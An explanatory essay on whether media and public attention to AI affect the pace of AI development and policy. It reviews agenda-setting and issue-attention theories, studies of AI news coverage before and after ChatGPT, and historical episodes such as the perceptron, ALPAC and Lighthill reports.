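# Media attention, the pace of AI development and the policy response

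## What is attention to AI, and how could it matter?

Attention to artificial intelligence (AI) is the notice that the press, the public, experts and officials give to the subject. Researchers usually measure it by counting newspaper articles, social media posts, web searches and parliamentary speeches. Press coverage grew sharply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the same period, investors put far more money into AI, governments began to write laws about it, and each new generation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could do more than the last.

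Attention, investment, capability and regulation have all risen together, so the rise alone cannot show which caused which. Publicity may have drawn in investors, whose money paid for better models. Or the models may have improved for other reasons, and journalists, investors and legislators all noticed at about the same time. The difference matters in practice because anyone who hopes to slow AI down by raising the alarm, or to speed it up by advertising its promise, assumes that attention affects the pace of development.

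### Whose attention, and how it differs from belief

Press attention and public attention need separate measures. Maxwell McCombs, a scholar of mass communication, describes the media agenda as the product of countless daily decisions by journalists and their supervisors, with no master plan. Pollsters have long measured the public agenda by asking some version of the Gallup Poll's question about the most important problem facing the country today. Expert attention appears in what researchers choose to study and discuss, and official attention appears in hearings, speeches and bills. Any of these can change without the others. For example, newspapers can carry AI stories every day while hardly anyone tells pollsters that AI is the country's main problem.

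That polling question measures salience, which is how important people rate an issue compared with others, rather than what they believe about it. A voter may believe that AI will destroy jobs, say so whenever a pollster asks, and never think of it when choosing a candidate. A dramatic news story can also push AI up the list of concerns without changing anyone's opinion of it. So a poll in which most people say they are worried about AI is weak evidence of political pressure, unless it also shows where AI ranks against issues like prices or health care.

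The effect of media attention on policy could also depend on its frame, the angle from which someone presents an issue. A set of articles that treats AI as an economic opportunity could push policy in the opposite direction from an equally large set that treats it as a danger.

### Four theories of what attention does

Agenda-setting is the process by which coverage or public discussion determines which issues people and officials think about. In the early 1960s, the political scientist Bernard Cohen suggested that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) reports the first empirical test of this idea, carried out during the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the voter lists of five precincts in Chapel Hill,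 North Carolina, and interviewed 100 people who had not definitely decided how to vote. Each person named the main problems that government should deal with, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also collected campaign news from the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information, and sorted the news and the interview answers into the same 15 categories.

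Voters' priorities matched the emphasis of the news almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Single outlets matched less closely (0.89 for major items on NBC, 0.63 on CBS), and the comparison covered only a handful of main issues, which makes a very high correlation easier to reach. A more telling check covered the 45 interviewees who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities agreed better with the news as a whole than with news about their own side, the opposite of what we would expect if they noticed only news about that side.

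McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that correlations do not prove agenda-setting, but defended their interpretation against two objections. The first was that voters and journalists might both have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought this implausible because few voters see a national campaign except through the news. The second was that editors might have followed their readers' interests. McCombs and Shaw doubted this because journalists and audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy, and none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill. The first defence is much weaker for AI, because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot and form a view of it without reading any coverage.

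While agenda-setting explains how issues gain attention, *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) examines why they lose it. Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", based on American concern about the environment. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and has alarmed some experts, but not the public. In the second stage, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who are also euphorically confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people slowly realise what a fix would require, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the present arrangements. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people become discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem because it is unpleasant, and others get bored, usually while a newer issue is entering its own second stage. In the long post-problem stage that follows, interest revives only occasionally.

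The last stage differs from the first, however, because agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of concern usually survive it. Downs gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, part of the American "War on Poverty", which was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the five areas for which the paper highlighted the contrast, activity averaged 66 percent more after the peak decade than before it. The peaks came either during the height of public concern or just after it. Reorganisation is an indirect measure of attention, and general growth in government could account for some of the 66 percent, but the result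 fits the claim that agencies and programmes outlast the concern that led to them.

AI may fit the cycle only partly. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting enough in themselves to hold people's interest. AI fits the second condition fairly well. It fits the others less clearly, because some people who warn about AI think everyone is at risk, and each new model gives journalists something new to write about.

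Neither theory explains why some periods of concern lead to a law and others don't. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed that problem in a 1984 book, and *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, gives a recent account of his framework. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and solutions, which specialists inside and outside government work on whether or not anyone is paying attention. The political stream includes the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who is in office. Now and then a short "policy window" opens, in which "policy entrepreneurs" can join the three streams. These are people who spend time, energy and money promoting a change. A focusing event, a sudden and widely reported event that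 draws attention to a problem, may help to open the window.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before officials can work out a response from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the window for policy change opens. Most of these windows close before anyone uses them. An idea that reaches the agenda must still be adopted, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines as the later step at which government formally selects one idea over its competitors.

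*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies the framework to 63 strategic AI documents of the US federal government from 2016 to 2020. It finds many broad statements about ethics but far fewer concrete ethical measures. One of Schiff's tentative explanations is that privacy looks like a problem engineers can fix, whereas seriously tackling inequality would conflict with accepted values and the aim of promoting innovation. On that reading, AI ethics had plenty of attention but lacked ready solutions. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of the framework, which is that its users don't always define its shared terms in the same way. An analyst who knows that a law passed can also nearly always find a "window" in hindsight.

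The remaining theory concerns money and research more than government. Sociologists of expectations study what promises about a technology do before the technology works. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises supply much of the momentum of new ventures, especially when investors must keep paying before any product has shown its value. Others in the field describe a cycle. A general promise attracts funders and users, who turn it into specific requirements. Developers then have to meet those requirements, and their success or failure strengthens or weakens the next promise. A company that raises money on the prospect of human-level AI is thus obliged to show progress towards it. Promises can also lose credibility. The example in *A Sociology of Expectations* is clinical biotechnology, where people debated fiercely whether the promises would come true,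 and failed expectations have sometimes damaged whole professions and industries.

### The possible links, in both directions

Attention could affect the pace of AI by several routes, and each has a return path.

One way attention could affect AI development is through investment. An investor who reads about AI every morning may fund a company he would otherwise have ignored, and the company can then buy more computing power and hire more researchers. Investment can also increase attention, because a record investment makes the news and a rich company can pay for advertising.

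Forecasts are a second route. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary so much that a date means little without the definition behind it. A forecaster who requires AI to outdo skilled professionals in every office job will tend to name a later year than one who requires good marks on a set of tests. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, and takeoff is the period, fast or slow, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A scenario describes a course of future events, which its writer may offer as a forecast or only as a possibility. A reader who checks it against what happened should know which.

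Experts follow the news like everyone else, so excitement among colleagues might lead them to expect AGI sooner, even without new evidence. Their forecasts also attract attention. A prominent scientist who expects AGI within a few years makes headlines, and a vivid scenario may reach people who would never read a survey of forecasts.

Media attention could make AI developers more cautious, because bad publicity can drive away customers and staff, or it could make them hurry when a rival's product gets publicity. Developers and their employees also create attention, through product launches and sometimes warnings, as when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026.

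Officials may act because voters care about AI, because they expect voters to care soon, or because experts and companies have persuaded them directly, which requires no public attention. Reporters also cover hearings and new laws, so when the number of articles about AI rises along with the number of bills, some of the increase in articles may be coverage of the bills.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

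Suppose a company releases a much better model in March, and both newspaper coverage of AI and investment in AI jump in April. The coverage could have attracted the money, but the model could also be a common cause of both. In that case, investors who had tested the model themselves would have invested even if no newspaper had mentioned it. Causation could also run in reverse, if investors had agreed on the funding in February and reports of the deal made up much of April's coverage.

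Timing helps to separate these accounts. If coverage regularly rises before investment, reverse causation becomes less likely. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) cites earlier work of this kind by Michael MacKuen, who found that over two decades American concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation closely tracked changes in national coverage. But a common cause could produce the same sequence, since journalists may react to a new model within hours while investors take months. Investment could also rise before the coverage that motivates it, because an investor who expects a wave of publicity may buy before it arrives.

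The effect of attention is easier to isolate by comparing cases where capability is roughly the same but attention differs. These could be two branches of AI that improved at a similar rate, only one of which became famous, or two countries with access to the same models but very different press coverage. Good matches are hard to find because journalists rarely choose their subjects at random.

In an experiment, the researcher can make that choice at random. Iyengar and colleagues paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch, on four successive days, what they believed was the previous evening's television news. The researchers had inserted real stories about one problem and removed stories about others, and they randomly assigned a version to each viewing session. In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence. Defence rose from sixth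 to second place in this group's ranking of eight national problems, but its rank did not change in the control group of 15. A second experiment found the same effect for defence and for pollution, but none for inflation, which viewers had already rated 18.5 out of 20. Viewers also gave the problems in the news more weight when they judged the president's performance, which gives officials a reason to care about coverage.

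These results rule out a common cause and reverse causation for the participants, which the Chapel Hill correlations could not do. The experiments were small, with 13 to 15 people in each group, and they tested only the step from news to salience. A similar experiment can't test how a nation's coverage of AI affects investment, because nobody can randomise that coverage. At least one experiment on AI policy has tested the step to officials. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) reports a field experiment in which persuasive stories about AI influenced US state legislators as effectively as technical information did. The experiment measured the legislators' engagement, which doesn't show how they would vote on a bill.

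## How much coverage has AI had, and who shapes it?

News coverage of AI was sparse in the 1990s, began to climb around 2009 and jumped after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The size of that jump is less certain, and studies of who shapes the coverage seem to contradict one another, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

### How researchers count coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the articles that match a keyword, but this count can be far too high. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, searched 18 popular English-language news sites and retrieved 15,539 articles. They removed 4,827 duplicates, 4,525 articles that never mentioned AI in the main text and 132 that weren't in English. Only 5,846 of the remaining articles mentioned AI, so the raw count was more than two and a half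 times the number of relevant articles.

Keywords also change meaning. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, looked at New York Times summaries from before 1986 and found that "robot" often meant a guided missile in the 1950s and a spacecraft in the 1960s. More recently, the label "AI" has spread to ordinary products such as running shoes, so a keyword count may now include articles about them.

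A newspaper that doubles its output will probably print about twice as many AI articles, even if its editors care no more about AI than before. Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for this, but a passing mention of AI still counts as much as a long investigation. Some researchers therefore count only articles whose main subject is AI, which gives much smaller numbers.

Search volume and social media posts reflect interest among people other than journalists, but both are imperfect measures. Google Trends shows only relative interest, and someone who types "ChatGPT" into Google may just want to open the chatbot. On X, French discussion of AI peaked in 2018, when much of it turned to conferences and business applications, so some of the posts counted were promotional. Fast and Horvitz checked their newspaper results against Reddit posts. Between 2010 and 2015, the share of AI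 posts that mentioned losing control of AI followed a similar path to the share in the New York Times, but Reddit users aren't representative of the public.

### From 1986 to 2024

Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They paid three people to read each paragraph and judge whether it was really about AI, whether it was optimistic, and which hopes or fears it expressed. They then calculated what share of each year's articles discussed AI.

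The share fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter" (a period of disappointment with the field), and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know why, but they point to two developments shortly before the rise. One was the revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. The other was a front-page story about a meeting on AI's long-term future, held by a panel that Horvitz had co-chaired. The increase in coverage could therefore have resulted from a technical advance or partly from earlier publicity, and data from a single newspaper can't distinguish between these explanations.

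Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. The share of AI articles mentioning a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. That result is based on only 231 mentions, and a paragraph counted if just one of its three readers saw the fear in it.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counts the articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. The number grew from 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023.

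The two series can both be right about the early 2010s, even though Fast and Horvitz saw a dramatic rise and Vicsek and colleagues saw almost nothing. Fast and Horvitz included any article with a relevant paragraph, so they would have picked up brief mentions years before editors began commissioning whole articles about AI. A steep rise from a very low base also looks flat on a chart that includes 2023.

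AI systems kept improving between 2019 and 2022, but the number of articles about them in these three newspapers fell, so coverage doesn't simply follow capability, at least over a few years. Neither series extends past 2024, so they can't show whether the events of 2026 attracted more coverage than ChatGPT did.

### The months around ChatGPT's launch

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the launch with the six months after. They chose news sites by traffic and left out those that required a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. The average number of AI articles rose from 132 to 842 a month, slightly more than a sixfold increase. Their abstract describes the increase as tenfold, but the monthly figures don't support that for the whole sample. Coverage did grow about tenfold at the five Indian sites, while BuzzFeed's only tripled.

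Even the sixfold figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. They doubted that this seriously distorted the sample. But only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from the six months before the launch, a share so low that it may reflect Google's selection of pages as well as Fox's editorial choices.

The increase didn't all come at once. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tracked online and television news for CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its release, but online coverage took about two months to pick up strongly. By then BuzzFeed had announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft (an investor in OpenAI) was putting a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google had announced a rival called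 Bard. Around the same time, television stations began to report on chatbots almost daily. Business channels, led by CNBC, ran stories steadily, while the cable news channels ran fewer.

This delay suggests that reporters were responding to more than the chatbot itself, which the public could already use in early December. Moves by large companies gave them more to report. But the number of users may also have kept growing over those two months, so the timing alone can't show how much of the coverage the companies prompted.

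### Who sets the angle?

The best-known evidence that companies lead the discussion is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen that examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of all the articles.

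Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company proposed to solve. Brennen linked this to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. A company's announcement is convenient for a reporter with little time or technical knowledge because it supplies a news event and an executive to quote. Five years later, Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, made a similar complaint to CJR, saying that coverage of ChatGPT tended to follow companies' own accounts of what their technology would do.

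In France, the government played a larger part in shaping coverage. The number of AI articles in nine national newspapers reached a high in 2018, the year President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. Between 2016 and 2019, about 23 percent of the text concerned government announcements, conferences and public support for start-ups. Another 18 percent concerned international economic conditions and the big American and Chinese technology companies. The names that most often appeared together were those of technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers and defence firms. However, being named does not mean being quoted, since an article that attacks Google also names it. Critics sometimes set the subject too. In 2015, an open letter about autonomous weapons, signed by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among others, prompted many French articles about the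 risks of AI.

Vicsek and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the view that powerful promoters lead the coverage. They studied 208 articles from the same three American newspapers, published between July 2021 and June 2022, and found little of what they call "hype rhetoric", such as claims that AI would revolutionise everything. More articles described AI as a disappointment than hyped it, but most did neither. Over half mentioned AI's limitations. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and few suggested that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

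The tone varied greatly with the newspaper and the people it quoted. In the table, an "invested" source is someone with a stake in the AI product under discussion, who may be a university researcher developing it.

| Articles studied by Vicsek and colleagues | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
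| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These results are closer to the British ones than the word "cautious" suggests. About three quarters of the American articles cited a company employee, so business was prominent there too. Brennen and Nielsen examined what prompted articles and who their sources were, while Vicsek and colleagues examined how extravagant the language was. Both sets of findings can hold, since a reporter can cover a product launch and quote the chief executive but still describe the product soberly.

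The dates also differ, with the British articles coming from a period of rising interest and the American ones from the lull before ChatGPT. So although Vicsek and colleagues published their study in 2026, it isn't evidence that newspapers were cautious about AI in 2023 or later.

The pattern in the table could arise because sources determine an article's tone, or because journalists who already plan a critical article look for critics to quote. Journalists also sometimes disagreed with the people they quoted. Among articles that cited only invested sources, 38 percent in the New York Times still emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent in the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper's own approach therefore seems to have had some influence on tone.

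### How the tone changed after ChatGPT

To see how the language of coverage changed, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. A sentence about artists who warn against AI images, for example, gets the label "Warning", with the artists as the speakers. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it. "Warning" labels tripled as a share of all labels.

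The researchers describe this as a shift towards alarmism, but the shares changed only modestly. The number of articles with danger-related language grew much more, because AI coverage as a whole grew. Applying the percentages to the monthly averages gives a rise from roughly 50 such articles a month to nearly 380, so an ordinary newspaper reader would have come across them over seven times as often.

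Two people also read 400 sentences that the software had linked to danger, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. In the remaining sentences, AI was often neutral or helped to prevent some harm. Much of the increase came from particular misuses, such as fraud, but vague references to "AI risks" also roughly doubled. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9 percent after the launch, although the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100.

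Labels for leaders, such as executives and politicians, and for people making statements also became more common. Ryazanov and colleagues think experts and leaders had gained a larger role in the coverage. The evidence on statements is weaker than it looks because journalists had also started to quote chatbots, which the software counted as speakers.

### Differences between countries and political camps

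*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI harms the news covers, using English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms. Of the 16,312 articles that reported harms, about half covered harms to society, including job losses and political deception. A third covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or escape its control, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental damage in 1.9 percent.

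Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent), but the gap is too small to tell us much, given GPT-4o's classification errors. Tested against human judgements, GPT-4o scored only 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it put about 15 percent of the test items into plainly wrong categories. The researchers reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70 percent of the relevant items.

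*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, compared coverage in six countries using a different set of categories, on which GPT-4o scored 0.90. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of South African articles, 37 percent of American ones and 25 percent of Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, received the most attention in Australia (39 percent) and the least in the United States (31 percent). The researchers retrieved 921,057 links and kept 178,172 from recognised news outlets, but because of paywalls and missing pages they could download only 31,252 articles. Their results therefore mostly describe free news sites, not the subscription newspapers studied by Fast and Horvitz and by Vicsek and colleagues.

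In the United States, 43 percent of articles in right-leaning outlets covered deliberate misuse, compared with 36 percent in left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often (36 against 25 percent) and socioeconomic and environmental harms less often (26 against 37 percent). They supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles, so a few outlets could heavily influence the right-leaning figures.

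Left- and right-leaning outlets disagreed more than these percentages show. Allaham and colleagues found right-leaning outlets warning that governments would use AI to promote left-wing ideas and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that AI could spread far-right conspiracy theories and that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour. Both sets of articles count as coverage of misuse or discrimination, but they would lead a legislator towards very different laws. On the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on the possibility of AI wiping out humanity.

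## Did earlier waves of publicity change AI research?

According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), several periods of public excitement about AI have ended in AI winters of disappointment and low funding. The familiar explanation is that researchers promised too much, funders believed them, and the money disappeared when the promises failed. Sociologists of expectations would find this plausible, and if it is right, publicity has both sped up and slowed down AI research. But Garvey also points out that AI insiders wrote most of the histories. Many of them had competed for the money, so their explanations need checking against the dates and amounts of funding.

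### The perceptron, 1958 to 1969

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. A neural network consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections when it gives a wrong answer. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the project, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

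The demonstration was modest. An IBM computer simulated a perceptron that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and it got 97 of 100 trials right. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the perceptron couldn't have told squares from triangles of about the same size, because it compared images only by how much they overlapped.

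Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but they hadn't invented all of their claims. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that a machine would soon exist that could perceive and identify its surroundings without any human training.

It is hard to show that this publicity brought in much money. ONR had decided to support the perceptron before the press event, where it announced that support. Marshall Yovits, the ONR official responsible, told Olazaran that government bodies need publicity to keep public support, and that publicity leads to more support. Yet Rosenblatt never got the large sums he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who also funded AI research at ONR, recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands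 or even millions. Denicoff thought ARPA's money went elsewhere because Rosenblatt wasn't promising a large practical benefit.

A colleague at Cornell remembered the sums differently. After Rosenblatt's death in 1971, he said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a condition in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited it to funding research of direct military relevance. But both men blamed funders' growing interest in applications, and neither mentioned embarrassment over the headlines of 1958.

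Popular histories often blame *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It contained proofs that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections couldn't perform certain tasks. Many readers concluded that all neural networks were a dead end, although the proofs didn't cover networks with more layers.

The book came too late to have started the decline. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute had given up in 1966, when its funding ran out, and the growth of American science funding had slowed from about 1965. The lack of a good way to train networks with several layers was also a serious technical obstacle. The book may have done more to stop people from returning to the field. Minsky boasted in 1981 that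 it had ended a literature of several thousand papers.

The publicity of 1958 did have one indirect effect, provoking Rosenblatt's rivals. Minsky said that he and Papert began their study when neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" that didn't seem to be leading anywhere. Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford group, thought Minsky was also upset to see a newcomer win so much press attention in a field Minsky had abandoned. Rosen was not neutral, since Minsky had attacked his work too, and Rosen was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier.

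A comparison with symbolic AI, the rival approach that Minsky and Papert worked in, is more informative than these recollections. Symbolic AI programs computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Its early successes were also "magnified into excessive claims" when they reached the public, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Yet from 1962 ARPA funding turned AI from a collection of small projects into a large field, and most of the money went to symbolic AI. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

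Some of the publicity for symbolic AI was even wilder than the perceptron's. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied saying this. The article also featured Shakey, a robot that Rosen's group built after switching to symbolic AI. Rosen told Olazaran that much of the article was rubbish but that it had brought the group "a lot of notoriety", and Olazaran had the impression that it helped them get funding.

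Symbolic AI and perceptrons both attracted extravagant publicity, but only perceptrons lost their support in the 1960s, so overblown claims can't have been enough to ruin a research programme. Symbolic AI suited the rapidly improving digital computers and had ARPA's backing. Yovits thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time, even if Rosenblatt had found the money.

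In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official version of the debate, that neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's rise to power. He starts from the view that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so he was likely to find a social explanation. The revival of neural networks in the late 1980s supports him to the extent that it proved the official version wrong, but it also depended on better training methods and computers than Rosenblatt had.

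### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer program that could translate only a restricted set of Russian sentences into English. Over the next decade, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on machine translation, and in 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. Its members included two former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field. ALPAC published its report in November 1966.

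Most of ALPAC's argument was about costs and delays, as Hutchins (1996) shows in *ALPAC*. The committee found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to return a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the final text, whereas outside contractors took at least 65. Uncorrected machine output took about twice as long to read, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation didn't exist and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

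The 1954 demonstration, which had once made the field look promising, did affect the verdict by making later work look like a step backwards. ALPAC printed some of the demonstration's translations beside the output of four newer systems and observed that the older translations were more readable. Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program only had to translate sentences it was built for, while the newer systems were working on unprepared text.

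Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and that an interest in the subject became almost shameful. He also gives evidence that the decline began before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Two other projects continued into the 1970s. ALPAC said the government had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, but Hutchins puts the true figure nearer $12–13 million because ALPAC's total included computer equipment, conferences and loosely related linguistics.

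He nevertheless agrees with the committee that the translations were poor and didn't seem to justify the expense. His main complaint is that it considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored what businesses might want. ALPAC favoured computer aids for human translators, and its chairman urged the government to fund research on language and computing on a reasonably large scale. But the general public and many scientists took away only the message that machine translation had failed.

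### The Lighthill report and the televised debate

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research when it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent about two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in 1972. It was published the next year, with replies by other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

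Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that recognise printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots and writing programs that solved problems in simple artificial worlds. He found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C, but so little in B that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

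Lighthill mentioned publicity as one of the field's troubles, writing that the "lamentable failure" of widely publicised predictions had embarrassed researchers who had never believed them. But he singled out a technical problem, the "combinatorial explosion", as the general cause. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively, so even a much faster computer soon falls behind. He thought that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of this.

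In June 1973 Lighthill defended his views in a BBC television debate at the Royal Institution in London with Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the American AI researcher John McCarthy. The programme's billing read "Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage" and mentioned forecasts that robots would compete with people by 2000. The debate came months after the report, so it can't have prompted the review. It may have carried Lighthill's pessimism to a much larger audience, but it is unclear whether it affected any grants.

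Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the Lighthill Report. An overview attached to an online copy of the report describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, although research continued. Olazaran says the cuts fell mainly on robotics, which fits the report, since Lighthill had supported most work in the other two categories.

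The Council had reasons for caution that had little to do with failed forecasts. Bushell notes that both Edinburgh and Sussex, the main British centres, wanted money for expensive American computers. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the Council steered the supposedly independent review at the outset. He also traces Lighthill's criticism to a career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Meanwhile, the Edinburgh department had been quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers. One of its leading scientists, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill in print.

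Publicity did make enemies for AI researchers in Britain, as it had for Rosenblatt. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who listed a "surfeit of publicity" among the reasons other departments resented them. But Fleck gave more weight to the researchers' light teaching loads, when their colleagues had heavy ones.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the early 1980s, publicity about a Japanese project seems to have helped AI researchers in other countries get funding. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year, $850 million computer programme emphasising AI that could use human language and reason from stored knowledge. Olazaran writes that the American and British governments reacted quickly with programmes of their own.

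His list of reactions probably credits Japan with too much. It includes the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the United States against Soviet missiles, and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium of private companies. ARPA's (by then DARPA's) Strategic Computing programme and Britain's Alvey programme, both launched in 1983, are stronger examples. The European Community began its own research programme, ESPRIT, in 1984.

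In Britain, specialists had begun to reconsider AI before the Alvey programme started. A research review meeting in September 1982 produced the findings that became the AI part of the programme. The next month, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a paper recommending a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had endorsed Lighthill's conclusions in 1973. The dates are consistent with a reaction to Japan, but they also suggest that the Japanese announcement gave people who already had a proposal a chance to get it adopted.

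The foreign programmes began well before the Japanese project could have delivered its main results, so its technical success can't explain them. Other governments had only an announcement and a budget to go on. But they also had another reason to fund AI, because companies were starting to sell expert systems, programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to a narrow problem such as diagnosing a fault. Expert systems were the most important commercial use of symbolic AI up to that time, and they could have attracted governments even without the Japanese project.

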